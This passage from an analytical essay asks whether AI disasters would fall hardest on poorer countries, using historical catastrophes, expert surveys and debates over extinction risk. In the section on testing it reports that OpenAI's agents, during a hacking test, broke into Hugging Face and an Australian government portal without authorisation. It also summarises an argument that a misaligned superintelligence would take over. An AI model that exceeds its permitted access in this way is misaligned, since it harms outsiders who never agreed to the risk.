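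Climate change is the clearest example of how talk of "humanity" can mislead. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) pointed out that Ord described the problem as the combined effect of "the choices of everyone in the world". Between 1990 and 2015, however, the richest tenth of people were responsible for 52% of carbon emissions and the poorest half for 7%. The countries most vulnerable to the damage are mostly poor ones that emitted very little.

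Jones cares about this partly for practical reasons. Rich countries played down their responsibility, poorer countries refused to accept equal obligations, and the dispute held up climate negotiations for 30 years. The Pandemic Agreement has stalled over a similar disagreement about who gives and who receives. Jones suggests that researchers ask the same questions about AI, but she does not answer them. She also presents justice as an addition to work on accidents and terrorism, so she too does not say that present harms should come first.

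### The exchanges of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Most critics responded by talking about present-day AI, though they could easily have replied that pandemics kill unequally, since WHO had ended the COVID-19 emergency less than a month earlier.

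The philosopher Émile Torres responded the same day in a series of tweets, which HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) published in edited form. "Extinction would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks," Torres wrote, while smaller dangers that harm marginalised people "don't get signatures like this". Torres agreed that marginalised groups would lose too if AI killed everyone, but argued that they would also lose if money went into preventing hypothetical disasters, because governments would go on ignoring their problems. Torres was arguing about whose problems get attention, not predicting that an extinction-level disaster would be unequal.

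The history of vaccines gives this some support. Rich governments committed tens of billions of dollars to COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but had spent far less over decades on a vaccine for malaria, which mostly kills African children. Yet spending out of self-interest can also help others, and COVID-19 vaccines eventually saved many lives in poorer countries. The claim about signatures also goes too far, since thousands of AI researchers, including Hassabis, signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In any case, the signatories' motives have no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

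Torres has also described those motives in different ways. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), published 12 days after the statement, Torres argued that AI leaders who talk about extinction are not really concerned about actual humans. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. According to Jacobin (2025), Torres believes that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. If they do, fear of extinction does not explain their behaviour well. The two accounts may fit different people, or both may fit someone who hopes to survive in digital form, but the elite's reasons for worrying are more complicated than the tweets of 2023 suggested.

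In another reply published that day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. The Pacific nuclear tests fit this well, because officials chose the site, received warnings about the wind and went ahead. The 1918 influenza virus does not fit, because nobody controlled it. A disaster in which people lost control of an AI system might have features of both.

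The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had a more direct reason for concentrating on the present. Her well-known 2018 study with Timnit Gebru found that commercial software misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women in photographs but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Buolamwini (2023) wrote that she did not believe AI systems by themselves posed an existential risk as superintelligent agents. The term "x-risk", short for existential risk, made her think of people whom AI was already harming or might soon harm. She told Eliza Strickland in an interview, *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that AI could kill people slowly by denying them health care, housing and work.

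Some of her examples were people the police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names three of them, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, and adds that "no one is immune from AI harm". In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union knew of six such arrests, all of Black people. This is strong evidence of a pattern, but the number of known cases is very weak evidence of its size because police often don't tell suspects that they used the software.

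The AI Now Institute made a similar case later that year in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*. It objected that warnings of extinction were far removed from how people used AI, and that AI was already doing disproportionate harm to the most vulnerable.

### Why unequal harm does not settle priorities

Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, and would kill 4% of people in poor countries and 1% in rich ones. The expected toll is then 400 deaths per million people in poor countries and 100 per million in rich ones. If present-day AI will cause 50 deaths per million in poor countries over the same period, the expected toll there from the future disaster is eight times as high.

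Now suppose the chance of the disaster is only 0.1%. Its expected toll in poor countries falls to 40 per million, slightly below the toll of present harms. The disaster is still four times as deadly to the poor as to the rich, so only the lower probability changes the comparison. If anything, the prediction that catastrophes hurt the weak most is a reason for people who care about the weak to worry more about them. Before 2020, the fact that pandemics kill the poor would have been an odd reason for governments to neglect pandemics.

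Putting present harms first therefore requires a further reason, and these writers give different ones. Buolamwini doubts that superintelligent AI is a danger in itself. Singh and Vale believe that existing AI already does harm as serious as the harms others fear. Torres believes that attention to extinction takes resources away from marginalised people. Someone could also hold that a society has a special duty to stop wronging people now, whatever the expected number of deaths.

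In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, that tested whether one concern displaces the other. People who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about it, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Torres's argument could still be right about money, because the experiments measured opinions, not budgets, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both concerns.

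The history of unequal catastrophes supports work on present problems that would make future disasters worse. Diabetes, crowded housing and a lack of hospital beds made COVID-19 deadlier, and governments could have reduced all three before the pandemic. Similarly, a country that can investigate a faulty welfare algorithm today would be better prepared for a larger failure. But this argument works only if future disasters are worth preparing for, and it has little bearing on present harms that are unconnected to them.

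### The case that extinction spares no one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the opposing view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies cannot reliably choose the goals of the AI systems they train, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them and leave nobody alive. In their view, this would happen regardless of which country built the system, or how rich or well governed other countries were.

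If they are right, preventing extinction is as much in the interest of the poor as of the rich. Most of the people it would save live in poorer countries, and they are younger on average, so each would lose more years of life to extinction. Rich countries could buy the first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, but they could not keep the benefit of preventing extinction for themselves, because it would protect everyone alive.

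Some people who hold this view compare superintelligence to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would not help much. But even a nuclear war might not affect everyone equally, because distance from the targets might matter even if money did not. Whether an AI disaster on that scale would affect everyone equally is a separate question from whether it would be worth preventing.

The argument depends mainly on how likely such a disaster is. In a 2025 article on the ethics of extinction, Torres reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Past catastrophes can't settle this question, since none came close to killing everyone. Cremer and Kemp warn that such numbers look more scientific than they are, which is a good reason to distrust a precise figure but not to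 assume that the probability is negligible.

Even if everyone benefited equally from prevention, its burdens might fall more heavily on some people than on others. Jones gives examples from climate policy, where new hydroelectric dams have displaced poor communities and demand for ethanol fuel has raised food prices. Restrictions on powerful AI could likewise do more harm to a country that hoped to use AI to make up for a shortage of doctors than to one that already had enough.

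An AI disaster that killed everyone would still be unfair. A small number of people would have decided to run the risk, expecting to profit from it, and everyone else would have had as little say as the people of Rongelap had in the Bravo test. Cremer and Kemp's question about who "we" are would therefore still matter, though for reasons unrelated to unequal death rates.

### Catastrophic and unequal

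Some researchers take the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously and also expect AI to do the most harm in poorer countries. Several of them have studied the question from Africa. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) accepted that AI with the wrong goals could cause a global catastrophe and argued that Southern countries could help prevent one. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers, and its government's decisions would matter if developers trained powerful AI there. They also cited the influence Southern countries had had on international rules about climate change and medicine patents, but they did not use history to predict who would die in a catastrophe.

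The argument about unequal harm came a year later, in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) described how future AI could worsen problems that many Southern countries already have. If machines replace cheap labour, countries that depend on it for their exports will lose their main advantage. Armed groups could use autonomous weapons in wars already under way, and Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Governments could automate surveillance where courts and civil society are too weak to stop them.

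The CIGI paper supports this focus on vulnerability with historical examples. It notes that between 1960 and 1980, about 25 of 45 African countries lived under one-party or military rule. It also describes how internet access in Myanmar rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and how people used the new platforms to spread hatred that worsened ethnic violence. Myanmar is a useful precedent because the technology came from abroad and did harm by worsening an existing conflict.

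Other parts of the paper are more speculative. Abungu and colleagues expect Southern populations to be easier for AI to manipulate, partly because these populations trust technology more and have had less schooling. They infer this from surveys of trust and studies of misinformation, not from any experiment in which AI tried to manipulate people in different countries.

They also discuss mass death and human extinction. They do not claim that extinction would be unequal, but they say that mass deaths in the South would be particularly unjust if the technology came from the North and mainly benefited people there. Their conclusion is almost the opposite of Singh and Vale's. They argue that the governments of poorer countries should try to influence advanced AI while companies are still developing it, because these countries are more vulnerable and could do little to keep out software that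 people reach over the internet.

In February 2026 Ireri and colleagues took up the same concern and proposed safety tests designed for African conditions, because a loss that Britain could absorb might overwhelm Kenya. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a July 2026 analysis of African AI policy, cites both their paper and work on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) focus more on exclusion than on death. They criticise the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, would have the same effects everywhere. They expect AI systems increasingly to decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, and to favour people with extensive digital records. A street trader who is paid in cash has few records and so cannot get a loan. Without it, her business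 stays small and leaves few records, which makes another refusal more likely.

Such a trader might lose her income even though her work was still useful. In Sen's terms, her entitlement would shrink without a food shortage, as the Bengal labourer's did. Lechuga López and Lara also expect rich people in poor countries to remain connected, so the sharpest divide could be between classes rather than countries.

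They think AGI might break with the past in an important way. Colonial rulers exploited people but needed their labour, which gave those people some importance, whereas an economy run by AGI might not need them at all. This is only a possibility, and some of today's technology brings more people into the economy instead. Kenyan lenders, for example, have used mobile-phone records since 2012 to offer small loans to people who had never borrowed from a bank.

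### Who argues from history

The table compares how these writers use the past. Torres's entry refers to the tweets of 2023.

| Writer | Expects unequal harm from AI? | Puts present harms first? | Use of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Vale | Yes | Yes | Blame colonial rule for vulnerability |
| Cremer and Kemp | Not their main question | No | Emergency powers and nuclear secrecy |
| Jones | Leaves it to later research | No | Figures on who caused climate change |
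| Torres | Yes, except in extinction | Yes | Argues from motives instead |
| Buolamwini | Yes | Yes | Argues from present cases instead |
| Abungu and colleagues (2024) | Yes, in most respects | No | Wars, dictatorships and Myanmar |
| Lechuga López and Lara | Yes, as the likeliest outcome | Not their question | Contrast AGI with colonial rule |

Jones and the 2024 CIGI paper by Abungu and colleagues make the most use of historical evidence. Jones has figures for who caused a global danger, but applies them only to climate change. The CIGI paper applies history to AI, but uses it to explain why some countries are vulnerable, not to show how many people died there in earlier catastrophes. Death rates from famines, influenza and COVID-19 play almost no part in the debate, although they are the most direct evidence for the claim that catastrophes harm the weak most.

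Some people claim that every powerful technology has done the most harm to those at the bottom of society. That claim is hard to test because it is so broad. Murray and colleagues' forecast of influenza deaths was specific enough for COVID-19 to show where it was wrong.

A similar forecast for AI would have to specify how the disaster would harm people. An attack on online banking, for instance, would first harm people with bank accounts, while a fall in demand for cheap labour would first harm people who depend on low-paid work.

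## AI disasters that most people would survive

An AI disaster could begin with an engineered virus, a failed payment network, a wave of job losses or an accident in a company's own tests. Each roughly resembles a past catastrophe, but they would harm people in different ways and so would have different victims. All four could happen without killing more than a few percent of the world's population, so some groups could be harmed much more than others.

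### How likely experts think these disasters are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk how likely each of 24 dangers was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The specialists could revise their answers twice after reading one another's anonymous reasons.

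Their average estimate for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21% if companies and governments took no new precautions, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. The estimates for "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers accidents as well as misuse, were almost identical. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was 11% even with precautions.

The experts' one-in-five estimate covers engineered diseases, malware and autonomous weapons together, so it isn't the chance of an AI-made plague alone. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would also count. Each expert rated only the dangers in their own field, which they may overestimate. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although at least one of them defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

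Saeri and colleagues asked experts which industries and organisations were most vulnerable, but not which countries, and 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Setting the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $100 billion also hides disasters in poor countries. That is about three-quarters of Kenya's annual output, so an AI failure could ruin Kenya's economy without reaching the threshold.

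The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, assesses the evidence for each danger but does not estimate its probability. It notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An AI-assisted biological attack is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody can reliably say how likely it is.

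### An AI-assisted pandemic

AI could help an attacker design or obtain a pathogen. Once released, it would spread like any other disease, so the lessons of 1918 and COVID-19 should apply better here than to other AI disasters. Crowded homes and jobs that people can't do remotely would again raise exposure, and existing illness and poor hospitals would raise vulnerability. Within most countries, poorer people would probably die at higher rates.

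How unequal death rates are between countries depends largely on which age groups the pathogen kills. Suppose that people in a poor country are twice as likely to die as people of the same age in a rich one. In the poor country, 5% of people are over 65 and 15% are under five. In the rich country, 20% are over 65 and 5% are under five. The table gives the poor country's death rate divided by the rich country's. The last column assumes that a vaccine prevents 60% of deaths in the rich country but only 5% in the poor one, where it arrives late.

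| Who the pathogen kills | Ratio without a vaccine | Ratio with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people over 65 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| People of all ages equally | 2 | 4.8 |
| Only children under five | 6 | 14 |

In the first row, people over 65 are 40 times as likely to die as everyone else, so the rich country has the higher death rate before the vaccine arrives. The vaccine multiplies every ratio by about 2.4, which is enough in this row to give the rich country the lower death rate.

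AI might also help researchers develop vaccines faster, which would save many lives but could widen the gap between countries. A vaccine that arrives after almost everyone has caught the disease creates little inequality because it protects almost nobody. But if a vaccine were ready within weeks, the countries that got it first could avoid most of the deaths, and no binding global rule yet requires them to share it.

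Even an equal supply of vaccines might not protect people equally. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, which clinics need to keep vaccines cold. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what WHO considers necessary for universal health coverage. Translation software could also make dangerous mistakes. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel found such software had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in languages that developers had neglected. A nurse who relied on it in an epidemic could give patients harmful advice.

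An attacker could change the pattern by choosing where to release the pathogen. If it began in a rich city with a large airport, that city could lose many people before anyone had a vaccine, as New York did in the spring of 2020. The attacker might also choose a pathogen because of whom it kills, and no one could predict that choice from the 1918 flu or COVID-19.

### Failures of power, payment and food systems

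The closest precedent for a failure of payments is the Bengal famine, in which people starved although the shops had food. If an AI-assisted attack shut down banks and mobile payments, even people with money in their accounts could be unable to buy anything. A family with cash and a full cupboard could wait for repairs, but a labourer who buys each day's food with that day's pay could not. A one-day failure would be a nuisance for most people, but a month-long failure could be deadly for the poor.

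Ireri and colleagues define such an event as a severe AI disaster if it happens suddenly, would not have happened without advanced AI, and does enough harm. It must kill or gravely injure thousands of people within months or hundreds within weeks, or cost a country at least 5% of its annual output. The economic threshold is about $180 billion for the United Kingdom, $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the African country with the smallest economy. The AI companies' standard for a catastrophe refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, so a loss equal to everything São Tomé produces in a century would fall below it.

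Their main example is a $200 billion loss, which equals about 150% of a year's output in Kenya and 6% in Britain. Kenya has $10 billion of foreign reserves, compared with Britain's $175 billion. They expect the loss would exhaust Kenya's reserves, could destroy its currency and would probably require decades of international help.

The example exaggerates the difference, because a small economy has less to lose. An attack would probably do less damage in dollars in Kenya than in Britain. If each country instead lost 5% of its output, Kenya's reserves would cover its loss, while Britain's would fall slightly short. Ireri and colleagues are right that Britain would recover more easily, but cheap loans from investors and payouts from insurers would help it more than its reserves would.

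They also point out that a failure in one system can spread to others. A power cut can stop water pumps, telephones and hospital equipment. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works most or all of the time. A country with few spare parts and engineers would take longer to restore each system, and people would die in the meantime.

### The greater exposure of rich countries

Rich countries have more for an attacker to disrupt. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and farming as much less vulnerable. Most workers in the poorest countries are farmers, and those who grow their own food could still eat if the banks closed.

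Records of cyberattacks show a similar pattern. Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026) reports about 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, almost 200 of them in the euro area. The region has about 4% of the world's people but had about a quarter of these attacks, almost six times the world average per person. Part of the difference may be because organisations in rich countries are more likely to detect and report attacks.

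Unreliable infrastructure can protect people by accident. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware in Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. The malware wiped out the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Andy Greenberg of *Wired* reported that the only surviving copy of some essential data was in Maersk's office in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the computer before the malware arrived. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers in ten days, which few African companies could have afforded to do.

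Efforts to prevent attacks can also cause disruption. In November 2026, airlines, banks and a network at the US National Security Agency suffered a week of outages. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), an Australian think tank's digest, relays a report that hurried repairs of software flaws found by AI had overwhelmed systems. Officials found no evidence that the outages were connected. If the report is right, this kind of disruption is greatest in the countries with the most software to repair.

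Poorer countries can also depend on digital payments. Most Kenyan adults use mobile money, so a failure there would quickly affect market traders as well as banks. *Central banks concerned about global payments systems attacks, study shows* (Marc Jones, 2026) describes a survey of 25 central banks. More than 70% said a 24-hour failure of key payment systems would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability, and only 8% expected offline payments to be widely available. Central banks in rich and emerging economies gave similar answers about failures in the private sector. The survey measured officials' worries about financial systems, but it didn't measure how long households could manage without money.

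Rich countries would probably suffer more attacks and lose more money, but poorer countries would probably have more deaths for each week a system was down, particularly where people depended on it and had no savings. Which group had the higher death rate would depend on whom the attackers targeted and how long repairs took.

### Who has AI for cyber defence

Organisations can protect themselves by repairing flaws in their software before attackers find them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws. Attackers could also have used the model, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations.

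Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* notes that the original group was mostly American and names 14 countries that joined in June, including India, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe. India is the only one of the 14 that is not high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

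Access also depends on the US government. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreigners from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting Mythos back. The government lifted the order on 1 July. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that African governments learned of the order from the news and had no way to appeal.

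Restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model resembles the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, when a few rich countries controlled the supply and could stop exports. But a factory can make only so many doses, whereas a company can give another organisation access to a model for little more than the cost of computing. Anthropic restricts Mythos because it has no safeguards that would reliably stop attackers from misusing such a model, and it knows of no other company that does. There was no similar reason to withhold vaccines, because nobody can use a dose to infect people.

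The danger of misuse is a good reason to vet users but a weak one to leave out whole continents. Anthropic says it intends to expand much further and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need tools of this kind. For now, it favours organisations whose software many people rely on, and estimates that an attack on any one of most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. This is an efficient way to protect the most people, but an attack on a system used only within a small country could not affect that many, even if the whole country depended on it.

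Software fixes also spread more easily than the protection from vaccines. A vaccinated person in London protects people in Lusaka only slightly, by being less likely to pass on the virus. When a company fixes a widely used program, it can send the fix to customers everywhere, including those in countries with no access to Mythos. These fixes help much less with software that a local bank or ministry wrote for itself, because nobody else is checking it.

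The comparison with vaccines is closer for delivery. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now to verify, disclose and repair the flaws that AI finds. An organisation with two overworked technicians will take longer to install a fix than a large bank. Until it does, the organisation can be less safe than before the fix was published, because attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

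Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Organisations without access then have to hope that they get defensive tools before attackers get such models. Getting access after an attack would do little good, just as vaccines did little good when they arrived after a wave of infection.

Abdillahi compares the restrictions with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, when US companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened security products. The controls eventually collapsed, partly because free software made them hard to enforce and partly because European countries acted together. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate for access as a group, because building their own AI could take five to ten years and buying Chinese models would replace one foreign dependency with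 another.

The weakened encryption later harmed Americans too. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers, including American ones, to use it. Similarly, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that unequal access to advanced AI puts even well-defended banks at risk. Banks are so connected that an attack on a small one can spread to others. Rich countries may therefore have a stronger selfish reason to share cyber defences than they had to share vaccines.

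### Sudden loss of livelihoods

If AI replaced many workers within a year or two, they would be in a similar position to Bengal's farm labourers, whose wages no longer bought enough food. In Sen's terms, people who have only their labour to sell lose their entitlement to food if nobody will hire them. People who own land, houses or shares would still have an income, and the owners of AI companies could become much richer.

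Rich countries might lose more jobs at first. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where fewer people work in offices. AI could make many of these workers more productive rather than replace them. In poor countries, the first to lose their jobs might be clerks and call-centre staff in the cities, who are better off than most people there. A farmer who grows her own food would be safer, although she might lose the money a relative sends from abroad.

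Countries differ more in their ability to replace the lost income. The International Labour Organization found that in 2023 about 86% of people in high-income countries had at least one form of social protection, such as a pension or unemployment pay, compared with less than 10% in low-income countries. A government without such a system would first have to identify the people who needed help and set up a way to pay them.

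A government would also need enough revenue to support workers who lost their jobs to AI. Suppose workers lose wages equal to 5% of national output. Kenya's government collects about 15% of output in taxes, so replacing those wages would take a third of its revenue. Britain's collects about 35%, so it would need a seventh. If an American company's AI replaced workers in Manila, much of the income that the Philippines used to tax would become profit in the United States. Higher US taxes on AI companies could pay for generous support for Americans, but the Philippines would have no claim on that revenue.

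A government that has the money to help the unemployed may not spend it on them. The United States reduced poverty during the pandemic by sending people cash, and poverty rose again when the payments ended. Americans who lost their jobs to AI could become poor because Congress chose not to help them, whereas a poorer country's government might not have the money to help.

The speed of job losses matters too, because losses spread over 20 years would give people time to retrain and governments time to build a welfare system. Ireri and colleagues exclude such slow changes from their definition of severe AI risk because these need different remedies. AI could also make food, medicine and advice cheaper, which would offset part of the loss for people who still had some income.

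### Harm from developing and testing AI

Governments tested bombs in parts of the Pacific where the people at risk could not refuse. AI companies also run tests that can harm outsiders who never agreed to them. During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

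An intrusion into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics showed that public bodies were at risk too. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for telling the government late. OpenAI also offered technical help and credits for cyber defence. On 27 May, weeks before the breach, Australia's Home Affairs department had warned 104 agencies that advanced AI was reducing the time they had to fix flaws.

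As in the Marshall Islands, the people who decided to run risky tests did not suffer the intrusions, and the victims had no say beforehand. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study saw the same division in AI risk generally. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention.

The harm was distributed differently, however. The United States tested nuclear weapons on remote atolls whose inhabitants had little power. OpenAI's agents broke into a well-known technology company, and another victim was the government of Australia, a rich country. There are no reports of deaths. Australia could also respond more forcefully than the Marshallese, who petitioned the UN without success. It began drafting a law on reporting such incidents, and an OpenAI executive agreed to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. The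 AI incidents support the claim that developers impose risks on outsiders, but not the claim that the poorest suffer most.

The known victims may be unrepresentative, because an organisation learns of an intrusion only if it notices it or hears about it from the company. A ministry with no security staff might never find out. Similarly, many COVID-19 deaths in Zambia went uncounted because nobody had tested the patients. This is a reason to look for hidden intrusions in poorer countries, but it isn't evidence that there were any.

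Poorer countries could be at greater risk when companies introduce AI tested mainly elsewhere. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa, so a model may be less accurate there. Ireri and colleagues compare this with WHO's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s. The campaign used much the same methods everywhere and failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker.

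Unlike the people of Rongelap, the clinics' patients are supposed to benefit. Where there is no doctor, a fallible AI system may be better than no advice. But few African countries can test imported models themselves. Orembo suggests pooling the continent's experts in a regional institute under the African Union. The institute could find dangerous errors before the tools reached patients.

### How far a few chosen cases can predict

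The inference from past catastrophes to AI rests on very few cases, and people who write about inequality choose some of them because they were unequal. Suppose that half of all catastrophes hit the poor hardest. The chance that four picked at random would all fit this pattern is one in 16. Four picked because they were famous examples of injustice would always fit, so we would learn nothing from them about catastrophes in general.

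Other disasters fit this pattern less well. In the First World War, a larger share of British officers died than of ordinary soldiers, although officers mostly came from wealthier families. The financial crisis of 2008 began in rich countries, whose economies shrank by more than 3% in 2009 while sub-Saharan Africa's kept growing. Vinod Mishra and colleagues (2007) found that in eight African countries, richer adults were more likely to have HIV than poorer ones. But effective HIV drugs reached most African patients years after they reached patients in rich countries, so there too access to treatment was far more unequal than exposure.

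The cases are also less independent than they seem. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 were both respiratory pandemics, and the vaccine shortage was part of the second. These cases provide good evidence about another pandemic but much less about a power failure. Ireri and colleagues recommend forecasting AI disasters from similar past events, but acknowledge that this works badly when data are scarce or the technology is new. They suggest using past episodes of mass violence and infrastructure failures that caused many deaths. Choosing only deadly events introduces a bias, because it leaves out failures that people repaired in time.

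Several expert bodies predict that AI will do the most harm to the least prepared. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel reached this conclusion about the Global South, and Research ICT Africa's *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance* says the same about AI-powered cyberattacks. Their reasoning about weak institutions and dependence on foreign technology is plausible, but it is largely the same reasoning that people draw from past catastrophes, so it adds less support than independent counts of victims would.

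A more basic difficulty is that an AI hazard may act with a purpose. Unlike a virus, a thief looks for people with money, and a hostile state attacks its enemies. Both may prefer rich targets, unless poor ones are much easier to attack. An AI system pursuing its own goal might choose targets by a standard unrelated to wealth.

If AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, the harm could gradually spread to poorer people. When it costs $10,000 in skilled work to break into an organisation, a thief has no reason to attack a village savings club that holds $2,000. If AI cuts that cost to $10, the club becomes worth robbing, as do thousands like it. The first large attacks might therefore hit rich countries hardest, while later ones might reach people who were previously too poor to be worth robbing.

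## AI disasters that few or none would survive

A disaster that kills a few percent of people can kill one group at many times the rate of another. If a disaster kills almost everyone, death rates must be similar across groups, because no group can lose more than 100% of its members. Inequality therefore seems to shrink as disasters get worse, but comparing the groups' survival rates can make it seem to grow.

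### Death ratios and survival ratios

Suppose a disaster kills 90% of a poor group and 80% of a rich one. The death-rate ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, so the death rates look almost equal. The survival ratio here is the share of the rich who live divided by the share of the poor who do. It is 20 ÷ 10, or 2, which means a rich person was twice as likely to survive.

James Scanlan, an American lawyer, has written about this property of ratios since 1987. His *Race and Mortality Revisited* explains that as an outcome becomes more common, the ratio between two groups' rates of experiencing it tends to shrink, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to grow. His main example is an exam in which two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages half a standard deviation apart. Moving the pass mark changes both ratios, although the groups' abilities stay the same.

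The table applies the same gap to disasters. Each person has some capacity to survive, which is on average half a standard deviation higher among the rich. Everyone below a certain level dies, and that level is higher in a worse disaster.

| Rich people who die | Poor people who die | Death-rate ratio | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 36.6% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 77.4% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
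| 80% | 91.0% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1.01 | 4.2 |

The poor have the same underlying disadvantage in every row. If the two groups started out the same size, about 80% of the survivors in the last row would be rich, even though the death rates there are almost identical.

Scanlan argues that neither ratio alone can measure how strong a disadvantage is, and prefers to estimate the distance between the two bell curves. He concedes that real distributions may have a different shape, which is a serious problem here because a few rich people might own a well-stocked shelter that no poor person has. The death-rate ratio is still useful for comparing the risks people faced, and the survival ratio helps to predict who would own the land and make the laws afterwards.

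A very high death toll also limits the death-rate ratio, however unfair the disaster is. About 16% of the world's people live in high-income countries. If 95% of humanity died and every survivor came from those countries, about 31% (5 ÷ 16) of the people there would have survived and 69% would have died. The death rate elsewhere would be 100%, so the ratio would be about 1.45 (100 ÷ 69), the highest possible with that death toll. If 99% of humanity died, the limit would be 1.07.

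This limit disappears if fewer than 84% of people die, because everyone in the rich countries could then survive. If everyone dies, the death-rate ratio is 1 and the survival ratio is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

### The Black Death and later plagues

The Black Death, the plague pandemic that reached Europe in 1347, killed a large enough share of people to test this reasoning. Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, estimates that it killed about half the population of Europe and the Mediterranean. *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* gives a lower range of 30–50% for Europe. Many historians assumed that such a deadly disease must have been equally likely to kill anyone.

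DeWitte and Wood (2008), in *Selectivity of Black Death mortality with respect to preexisting health*, tested this assumption by comparing skeletons from East Smithfield, a London cemetery for plague victims, with skeletons from Danish towns, where people had died in ordinary times. Some bones and teeth had marks left by earlier illness or poor nutrition. If the plague had killed at random, people with these marks would have faced no extra risk from it.

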